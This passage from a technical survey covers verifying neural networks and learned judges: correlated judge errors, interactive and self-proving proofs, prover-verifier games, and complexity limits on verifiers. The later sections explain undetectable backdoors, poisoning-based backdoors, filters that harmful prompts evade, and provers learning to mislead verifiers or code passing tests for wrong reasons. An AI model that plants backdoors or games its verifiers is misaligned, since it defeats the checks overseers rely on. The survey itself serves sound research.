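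### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

That assumption often fails. Suppose a model writes a faulty program on 5% of tasks, and a judge misses 10% of the faulty programs in its test set. If the judge misses the same share of this model's faulty programs, it accepts a faulty program on 0.5% of tasks. But if both models learned the same error about a software library, the judge might miss 80% of this model's faulty programs, and so accept one on 4% of tasks.

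Requiring several judges to accept an item lets fewer unsafe items through only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of unsafe items, all three accept 0.1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they err on the same items.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that shared errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, and the better models are also right on some of the remaining 16%, then a better model loses a mark for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

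| Model's true accuracy | Share of answers the judge marks as correct |
|---|---|
| 84% (a copy of the judge) | 100% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 89% |
| 100% | 84% |

Real models fit this pattern closely enough for it to matter, though not exactly. Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right. The resulting order differed strongly from the true one. They also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and the ranking stayed almost intact. A judge's accuracy can therefore matter less for ranking than whether its errors depend on the model it is marking.

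Language models also tend to prefer their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists. A judge from another company may not remove such biases, since *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that the literature reports errors in the same directions across model families. The paper's own data show how hard it is to measure a judge independently. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. If the judge makes the same mistake as the labelling model on one of those 39, its verdict counts as correct.

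### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can correct a judge's bias even if no one knows its cause. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a model's answers to 100,000 questions. On a random sample of 500 other questions, experts accept 80% of the answers and the judge accepts 86%. The judge's acceptance rate is about six points too high, so the corrected estimate is 79%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average whatever the judge's bias, but the correction comes from only 500 labels, and more verdicts from the judge do not make the correction more precise.

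Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdict and whether an answer is actually correct (1 if so, 0 if not). No unbiased method can make n random labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, then ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

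The proof compares two variances. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, so s has variance b(1 − b). Let r be the probability that an answer is correct, given the judge's verdict on it. Once the verdict is known, the variance that remains is r(1 − r), so

1 − ρ² = E[r(1 − r)] / (b(1 − b)),

where E is the average over all answers. Now treat r as a forecast and give it credit for the probability it assigned to what turned out to be the truth. Its average credit is

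A = E[r² + (1 − r)²] = 1 − 2E[r(1 − r)].

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's ordinary agreement with the truth lies between ½ and b, then A is at most b too. It follows that E[r(1 − r)] is at least (1 − b)/2, and therefore

1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b) ≥ ½.

For example, suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. But high agreement does not guarantee that fewer labels are needed. A judge that accepts a random 90% of the answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gets the average right, but it does not reduce the number of labels needed.

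If the judge makes only a fraction f as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the factor rises from 2 to 2/f. If it makes half as many, each label could be worth up to four labels without the judge. A judge can therefore save a lot of work on weak models, or on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. It saves the least on a new model that is better than any available judge, and expert labels cost the most for such models.

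In the experiments, the factor on MMLU exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects did not help much. With Claude judging GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six of them. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

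Correcting a judge can still be worthwhile when the aim is to find the best few candidates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a corrected cheap judge found a given share of these candidates at lower cost than a frontier model, but only the frontier model found them all.

### Learning a verifier that withstands retries

The guarantees described so far hold only on average. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask when a learned verifier can give a stronger one. Their verifier checks step-by-step solutions written in ordinary language. Given a problem and the steps so far, it answers YES if the latest step follows and NO if it does not. It checks a whole solution, called a trace, by examining each step in turn and reporting the first faulty one.

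What they call a simple verifier comes with an average guarantee. The learner receives random traces, each labelled with its first faulty step, and must find a verifier that errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is then enough to pick any verifier that makes no mistakes on

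m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

training traces. The reason is that a verifier with an error rate above ε gets through m traces without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and there are at most |H| such verifiers. For a class of about a million verifiers, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, m is about 1,700. If H contains only one verifier, ln|H| is zero and the formula becomes the 3/n rule.

Balcan and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails in ordinary use. A model told that its fifth step is wrong will replace that step and try again, and it can repeat this until the verifier accepts. The revised traces no longer come from the distribution on which the verifier was trained, and the chance of accepting a wrong trace grows with repeated attempts, as in the table above.

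A trustable verifier has to meet a stricter standard. The problems come from a fixed distribution, but the traces can be anything. On all but a fraction ε of the problems, the verifier must accept every correct trace and reject every faulty one, so no number of retries will get a faulty trace accepted on those problems.

Surprisingly, the same formula for m applies, but it now counts problems instead of traces, and the result needs stronger assumptions:

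- The class H contains a verifier that is right about every trace.
- For each training problem, a reliable source supplies all the correct traces, and there are only a few of them.
- The set of possible steps is finite.

The learner uses the last two assumptions to produce every possible first mistake. At each point along a correct trace, it lists every next step that would depart from all the correct traces and labels it faulty. Every faulty trace must include such a step, so a verifier that rejects them all cannot accept any faulty trace for that problem. With 20 steps per solution and 1,000 possible steps, the list has about 20,000 entries per problem. If a step can be any sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible steps, which is too many to list.

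"Correct" here means that the trace matches the reliable source, so the verifier also rejects valid solutions that the source would not have produced. When each problem has only one accepted solution, one can use such a verifier to solve it by trying every possible first step until the verifier outputs YES, then every second step, and so on. When there are few possible steps to choose from, learning to verify in this strict sense is therefore about as hard as learning to solve.

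Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that sees one random correct trace per problem and no faulty ones. Their method keeps every verifier in H that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all of these verifiers do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the method never accepts a faulty trace, but it may reject too many correct ones. For a class of a million verifiers, the bound is about 690 million training traces to accept at least 90% of the correct traces on 99% of problems. The bound is this large because it grows with |H| rather than with its logarithm.

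For some classes, no other method does much better. In one such class, all possible traces are divided into |H| groups, and each verifier rejects exactly one group. From each correct trace in the training data, the learner can conclude only that the trace's group is not the faulty one. If it has seen fewer than |H|/4 traces and must accept at least half the correct ones, it has to accept many groups it has never seen, and one of them may well be faulty. Other classes are much easier to learn. If the verifiers differ only in which of n axioms they allow, the learner can allow just the axioms that appear in correct traces. The number of traces it needs then grows with n, although there are 2ⁿ verifiers.

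The first assumption is the hardest to justify for a neural network, because nobody can confirm that some setting of the weights gives a perfect verifier. The bounds are also very loose for large networks. With a million 16-bit weights, ln|H| is about 11 million, and m exceeds a billion for ε = 1%.

When the set of steps is small, testing the finished verifier avoids both problems. The test uses 300 new problems and runs the verifier on each problem's correct traces and every possible first mistake. If the verifier makes no errors, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that it is fully reliable on at least 99% of problems from the same source. This test requires no assumption about H, but it needs the complete list of mistakes, so it doesn't work for free-form text.

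### Proofs from an untrusted model

One can also keep the verifier simple and make the learned model prove its answers. The theory of interactive proofs, which began in the 1980s, describes how a verifier with limited computing power can check claims by a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier asks questions, the prover answers, and the verifier accepts or rejects. Two conditions must hold:

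- Completeness: for every true claim, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept.
- Soundness: for every false claim, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above a small number s, the soundness error.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of cities and roads are different, meaning that no renaming of the cities turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its city names and asks the prover which one it is. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and any prover is right only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is therefore about one in a million. This probability holds for every pair of networks and every prover, because the only randomness is in the verifier's choices.

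The certificate checkers described earlier are one-round proof systems with a soundness error of zero. Much more can be proved if the verifier can ask questions and a small chance of error is allowed. Every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, so every true property of a ReLU network in exact arithmetic has one. Interactive proofs therefore avoid the earlier obstacle that some true properties probably have no short certificate, but the prover may still need exponential time.

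In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to be the prover. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that people have proved sound. A model is β-self-proving if, on a random input from some distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. This probability averages over inputs, but soundness holds for each input, so the user can rely on any answer the verifier accepts without knowing anything about the model. A rejection leaves the user in the same position as an "unknown" result.

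Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As a proof, it supplies the numbers 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 53. A false claim has no proof. The number 1 also divides both, for instance, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no pair of coefficients gives 1.

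Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

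During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own proofs and learned only from those the verifier accepted. It needed no further examples, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor. Training on the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor, took little more than an hour and worked better.

In the second row, the model was right on nearly 99% of the pairs but could prove its answer on only about 60%. Most of the other answers were also correct, but the user could not tell which.

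Reinforcement learning from a program's checks has since become common in training large language models. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their method, but it does not automatically provide the same guarantee. If the program only runs a set of tests on the model's code, it can accept faulty code, and the model may learn to write code that passes the tests for the wrong reasons. Per-input soundness requires a verifier that someone has proved sound for the task, and nobody has one for "this answer is harmless". Each task also needs its own verifier in this approach and, so far, its own trained model.

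### When the verifier is learned too

For tasks without a fixed verifier, researchers have tried training both the prover and the verifier. Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, in which a prover network sends one message and a verifier network decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier is trained to give correct verdicts, while the prover's objective differs at least partly from the verifier's. This training is meant to teach the verifier to accept only messages that a prover cannot produce for false claims.

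Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that an equilibrium of this one-message game need not be a valid proof system unless the strategies are restricted. In their own protocol, the two networks exchange several messages. The verifier's loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest on any false one. The prover's loss is lowest when the verifier accepts everything. The verifier commits to a strategy, and the prover then picks its best response. They prove that if the problem has a valid proof system, the equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems, up to small tolerances.

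The theorem describes the result of perfect training. Two things prevent real training from reaching it, or at least prevent us from knowing that it has. First, the losses depend on the worst-case input, but training uses a finite set of examples and usually reduces the average error. Second, gradient descent at best finds a strategy that no small change would improve, and a very different prover might still fool the verifier.

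In the first experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were the same apart from their labels. With several rounds of messages, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. It could pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. Verifiers too small to solve the task alone gained the most from the prover. The other protocols did not improve performance here, and in the one-message game the verifier cannot ask questions.

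The second experiment was closer to practical use. Hammond and Adam-Day took human solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier, and GPT-4o was the prover. Over eight rounds, they trained both models on conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained without a prover.

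Part of that gain came from a weak baseline, because the verifier without a prover had come to reject nearly everything. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose a great deal, while that of the verifiers with provers hardly changed on average.

They also ran the protocols ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and the one with two provers that cannot talk to each other did best. This count indicates soundness better than average accuracy does, because repeating the conversation does not correct these errors. But it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers that took part in training. Experiments like these can show that a learned verifier is unsound, but they cannot establish that it is sound, because soundness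 is a claim about every prover, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

Hammond and Adam-Day report that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found a language model acting as verifier became harder to fool during training. Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They found that judges did better after a debate than after listening to one persuader, but only a little better than on their own.

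Newer judges often run explicit checks before they give a verdict, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys such systems. If a judge runs a proof checker, the result of that check is as reliable as the checker, but the final verdict is less reliable if a learned model chooses what to check and how to weigh the results.

Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods should not, in their current form, "be understood as guaranteeing safety". They also mention that training could make the prover better at misleading people, because the prover improves partly by learning to mislead the verifier.

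## Can a learned verifier itself be verified?

Let V be a learned verifier, a trained network that takes the weights of another network N as input and outputs "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a fixed kind of property. Complexity theory and cryptography limit how often V can be right, how easily anyone can prove it sound, and what V or any other efficient program can find in N's weights.

### Small networks and hard questions

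V cannot be small and also right about every network, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The argument has five steps:

1. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete.
2. Suppose that for every length n there is a network Vₙ that correctly answers every question n symbols long, and that the size of Vₙ grows only polynomially with n.
3. Such networks convert into logic circuits of polynomial size.
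4. Every problem in coNP then has polynomial-size circuits. So does every problem in NP, because reversing a circuit's output swaps "yes" and "no".
5. In that case the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, as Karp and Lipton proved in 1980.

Few complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy collapses. Unless it does, there are infinitely many question lengths at which V must answer at least one question wrongly or with "unknown".

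Step 3 relies on results by Maass that cover very general families of networks. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) summarises these results. The weights must have a limited number of digits because, as Froese and colleagues note, ReLU networks with unlimited precision can compute more than circuits can. This exception doesn't matter in practice, since no computer can store such weights.

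P ≠ NP would not be enough for the conclusion, because it only rules out a single program that is fast at every input length. Training might take a thousand years and still produce a network that answers quickly. The class P/poly allows for this because it contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on the time needed to find each one.

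Karp and Lipton's proof concerns statements that combine "for every" with "there is", such as "for every u, there is a v that makes the formula φ(u, v) true". If small circuits can decide whether a formula has a solution, they can also find one. They check whether a solution exists with the first variable false, set that variable to false if so and true if not, then repeat this for the next variable. A single circuit C can therefore produce a suitable v for each u, and the statement becomes "there is a C such that, for every u, φ(u, C(u)) is true". Repeating this swap of quantifiers shortens any longer chain to two.

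The same procedure can test V's "violated" answers on networks built from logical formulas. For a formula with 100 variables, at most 200 further questions either lead to a real counterexample or expose a contradiction in V's answers. If V wrongly answers "holds" at the start, the questioning ends there, so this test cannot detect the error.

The argument might seem not to apply to a language model, because it can reason at length. Theorists often compare transformers with circuits because both work in a fixed number of parallel stages, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per value can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it answers without writing out intermediate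 steps. AC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth that use only "and", "or" and "not" gates. These circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

This rules out some very easy verification questions. Take a chain of n units that starts from 0, in which each unit either passes on its value v or replaces it with 1 − v. The output is 0 if the number of replacements is even and 1 if it is odd. A model that answers without intermediate steps cannot decide, for chains of every length, whether the output is below ½. If it can write one reasoning step per unit, it can follow the chain. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve every problem in P/poly. They cannot solve any others, because all the steps together form a polynomial-size computation and the size argument still applies.

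### How much the worst case matters

The argument rules out only a perfect V. A V could still be right about every network that anyone ever trains while failing on one contrived network at each length.

Soltanalian's work on noisy weights implies that the failures cannot all be so isolated. Suppose V is right on at least 80% of the noisy versions of any network an adversary picks. In Soltanalian's construction, noise almost never changes the correct answer, so one could solve logical formulas by repeatedly adding noise and running V, then taking the majority answer. A circuit with a well-chosen set of noise samples built in could do the same, and the hierarchy would again collapse. Unless it does, V fails on more than 20% of the noisy versions of some networks. But an adversary still has to construct these networks, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones.

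V can also use the interactive proofs described in the previous section to get help from provers it does not trust. Hammond and Adam-Day note that an efficient verifier can handle every problem in NEXP if it has two provers that cannot communicate with each other. A small V could therefore confirm properties that it cannot decide alone, as long as no prover can mislead it.

### Proving that V is sound

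The size argument does not prevent V from being sound, since V can answer "unknown" to every hard question. But before relying on V, users would need a proof that

for every network N and every x in X, if V(N) = "holds", then N(x) lies in Y.

In an ordinary property, N's weights are constants and only x varies, but here the weights vary too. Each unit multiplies weights by activations, so the constraints contain products of unknowns, which the linear programs that exact verifiers use cannot express. The proof therefore needs a more powerful verifier, W. If W is also learned, someone has to prove that W is sound, and so on without end. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem about filters that screen a language model's prompts and answers. They ask how one would align a filter that is as powerful as the model.

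In a simple case, a learned verifier can be proved sound, meaning that it never answers "holds" when the property fails. Let N(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where x is between 0 and 1 and both weights are between 0 and 2. The property is that N(x) ≤ 1 for every such x, which is true exactly when w₁w₂ ≤ 1. Suppose training produces a verifier V that answers "holds" exactly when w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2. V is sound because w₁w₂ is never more than ((w₁ + w₂)/2)², which is at most 1 whenever V answers "holds".

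If training had set the threshold at 2.1 instead, V would be unsound because it would accept w₁ = w₂ = 1.05, which gives N(1) = 1.1025. Only about 2% of the networks it accepted would violate the property, so a small test could easily miss the error. Checking the property for a fixed pair of weights takes one multiplication, but proving V sound means comparing the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 with the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

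Wurm's results on uncertain weights, described earlier, show how much harder this can make the problem. For networks without ReLUs, letting the weights vary within small intervals moves verification from P to ∃ℝ-complete, making it as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It stays that hard even if the intervals shrink as the network grows.

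Two consecutive weights can encode an equation such as ab = 1, and a condition on the outputs can add another, such as b + b = a. If a and b are positive, these equations force a = √2. A counterexample may therefore require irrational numbers, unlike the short counterexamples that put ordinary verification in coNP. Integer programming does not solve the problem either. Wurm points out that a polynomial-size integer program for it would imply ∃ℝ = NP.

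Wurm also shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether every choice of weights in the intervals is safe for every input is complete for ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for statements about all real numbers. This is the same as deciding whether the simplest possible V, which answers "holds" for every network in the intervals, is sound. Deciding whether a learned verifier is sound is therefore at least this hard in general.

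The hardness proof uses weights shared between two connections, as in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open the case where each weight has its own interval and appears only once. The proof also treats weights as real numbers. If they have a fixed format, such as 16 bits, a counterexample again has a short description and the soundness question is back in coNP. The problem would still be enormous in practice, since a soundness proof for a verifier of ACAS Xu networks would involve about 13,005 unknowns instead of five, because every weight and bias would be unknown as well as the inputs.

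### Verifying one pair of networks

Engineers can avoid products of unknowns by fixing one V and one N and verifying them together, but V's answer about N is then a constant. If that answer is "unknown", the soundness statement is true whether or not N has the property. If it is "holds", the soundness statement reduces to the original property of N, which an exact verifier has to prove without any help from V.

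V can contribute more if it judges inputs instead of networks. Suppose a classifier labels a point of the square "high" if the running example's output y is more than 1, and "low" otherwise. V accepts the points with x₁ ≤ −0.1. If either coordinate of an accepted point changes by up to 0.1 within the square, x₁ is still at most 0, where y is at most 1, so the label remains "low". An exact verifier can prove this for all accepted points at once, because both networks have fixed weights.

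Once V is verified, a single run of it certifies a new point as robust, whereas an ordinary robustness proof covers only the box around one known input. However, the proof for V must cover the entire input space, which is practical only for small networks, and engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain either network. If V judges networks, the regress ends only if the last verifier in the chain is trustworthy for some other reason, such as being a small checker with its own proof.

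### Behaviour that no efficient examiner can find

A supplier can also hide a backdoor in a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. Without the key, no efficient program can tell this classifier from one trained honestly, though the exact result depends on what the examiner can see.

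| Examiner's access | Classifiers covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the classifier but not see its weights | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Sees all weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain problems about lattices, used in modern cryptography, are hard |
| Sees all weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | Finding a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph is hard |

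In the first row, the examiner cannot find any input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. In the other two rows, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Wurm's theorem on detecting backdoors, described earlier, concerns the hardest networks and needs no cryptographic assumption. It neither implies the results in the table nor follows from them.

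An efficient examiner here is any program, possibly using random numbers, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the classifier. This includes learned examiners that take polynomial time to train and run, as well as all efficient programs written by people. Ball and colleagues' theorem is similarly general. It shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models respond to harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Neither theorem is a reason to trust a learned examiner less than any other efficient one.

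The backdoor theorem does not cover exhaustive verification, since a complete verifier with enough time would find the small change that reverses a decision. It also does not cast doubt on existing proofs. Every input to a backdoored classifier has a close neighbour with a different label, so a sound verifier never proves robustness at that distance. If the verifier is also efficient, it must almost always fail to prove robustness for classifiers without the backdoor from the same training procedure, or its answers would reveal which ones have it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a roadblock to certifying robustness.

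Networks trained for verifiability can avoid this problem. If α,β-CROWN proves that a network is robust within 2/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, no secret key can change the image's label within that radius, apart from the rounding problems discussed earlier. A backdoor that needs a larger change, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, remains possible.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on the attacker's access. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model then has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn this too, so the attacker cannot install a backdoor whose triggers are too hard for the defender to learn.

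Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. When the secret was a random key that made the rule hard to learn, neither did better than chance. The result assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part to obtain.

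### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client may be able to remove hidden behaviour without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the client picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. With n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 57, the correct answers are 77, 73 and 50. Even if the program is wrong about 20 + 30, all three answers are right more than half the time, so the client can repeat the procedure with different values of u and take the majority result.

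The paper extends this approach to trained models, and the client only needs to be able to run the model. The result is accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. But the proofs assume that the correct answers closely follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and nobody knows such a pattern for the correct labels of photographs.

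A remedy that needs weaker assumptions, analysed by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, is to add random noise to each input and average the outputs. This works if the secret change is much smaller than the noise, but a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor with a larger change. Further training may not help, because any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A client could instead demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, but the random numbers used in training would have to come from a source the company does not control.

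## Guarantees for language models and other general-purpose systems

Verifying a language model involves two separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Engineers lack a verifier that can finish computing useful bounds for a very large transformer. They also have to specify a property worth proving, which could require defining what counts as a harmful answer.

### What attention does to bounds

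A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers derived from one by numbers derived from the other and adding up the products. Softmax then turns one token's scores s₁, …, s_K into weights

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)),

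which are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output is the average of the tokens' values with these weights.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty of verifying transformers, compared with older networks, to their products and softmax. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas each product in a ReLU network has a fixed weight as one factor. Suppose both quantities equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow −1. The tightest linear lower bounds on a product qk over these ranges, q + k − 1 and −q − k − 1, still allow −1 when q and k are 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 solves this example, but a large model has far too many such products to split them all. *Parameterized Abstract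 Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) describes adjustable bounds for products, similar to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and their advantage over earlier bounds grows with the network's depth.

Softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately gets a range of 0.24 to 1.76 for the output.

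Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to avoid this loss. Raising one score moves the output steadily towards that token's value, so the lowest output occurs when every score is at one end of its range. The tokens with the smallest values should have their highest scores and the rest their lowest, which leaves only K + 1 combinations to try instead of 2ᴷ. For three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 and scores between −1 and 1, these are the four candidates:

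| Tokens at their highest score | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Value 0 | 0.32 |
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.60 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The true minimum is 0.32, while bounding each weight separately gives 0.19.

The improvement is large on easy problems. For small attention models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 and 49 image patches as tokens, the method raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust from 46.5% to 92.5%. For all ten digits, with 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it knows only a separate range for each score. A better method would have to use the fact that the scores all depend on the same input.

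### From small image models to GPT-2

In the 2026 competition, verifiers struggled even with vision transformers of fewer than 80,000 parameters. The memory of a single graphics processor is one practical limit on verifying larger models, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting the work between two processors.

For a network with more than a billion weights in one layer, splitting both the weights and the coefficients of the bounds across processors cut the memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, this method uses intervals for some hidden units, which changed the final bounds by more than 700 on a six-layer network. Splitting only the weights does not change the bounds, and it reduces peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But it saves almost nothing during branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory. One network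 had 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes. The only transformer in these experiments had about 75,000 parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a verification method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method replaces all the model's layers with a single linear function that is accurate near one input, and adds an allowance for the error. The aim is to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input's representation changes by up to 0.002. The method proved this for 45 of 50 texts when comparing the top token only with the rest of the 20 most likely tokens, but for only 20 texts when comparing it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

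These certificates are not proofs, because the error allowance is estimated from samples and doubled for safety. A search for counterexamples on 450 combinations of input and radius found none, which is the same kind of evidence that SobolBox relies on. Zhang and colleagues also give a proven limit on the error, but it is much looser. On a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven limit. The certified property is also weak. A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificate does not cover replacing even one word.

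*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) allows for synonyms in verifying interpretable replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model using features that people can label, such as "cultivating a pathogen". A safety auditor might read these features to decide whether to block a request. The property to be proved is that the replacement and the original differ by at most δ on a set of inputs to one layer, an equivalence property like those for compressed networks. Ladner and Althoff proved such limits for every layer of GPT-2 and for some replacement networks of Llama 3.2 1B. Training the replacement with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2.

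Even after that training, a proof could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would survive a change of wording. This is partly because the language model itself is sensitive to wording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. In those cases the model is not robust to synonyms, so even a better verifier could not prove that it is. An auditor also has to trust the features' labels, which another language model usually writes.

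Each of these proofs covers one layer, and Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They propose linking the proofs by showing that everything one block can output lies in the set of inputs already verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set is still about five times too small for this.

### Proofs shortened by understanding a model

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement, can also make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

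The trained models all use roughly the same algorithm. The attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the models copy whatever they attend to. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 receives about 53% of the attention, and for 15, 10, 10, 10, the 15 receives more than 99%. A proof that uses this structure can handle many inputs together.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
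|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the attention scores and the copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking each part exhaustively | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

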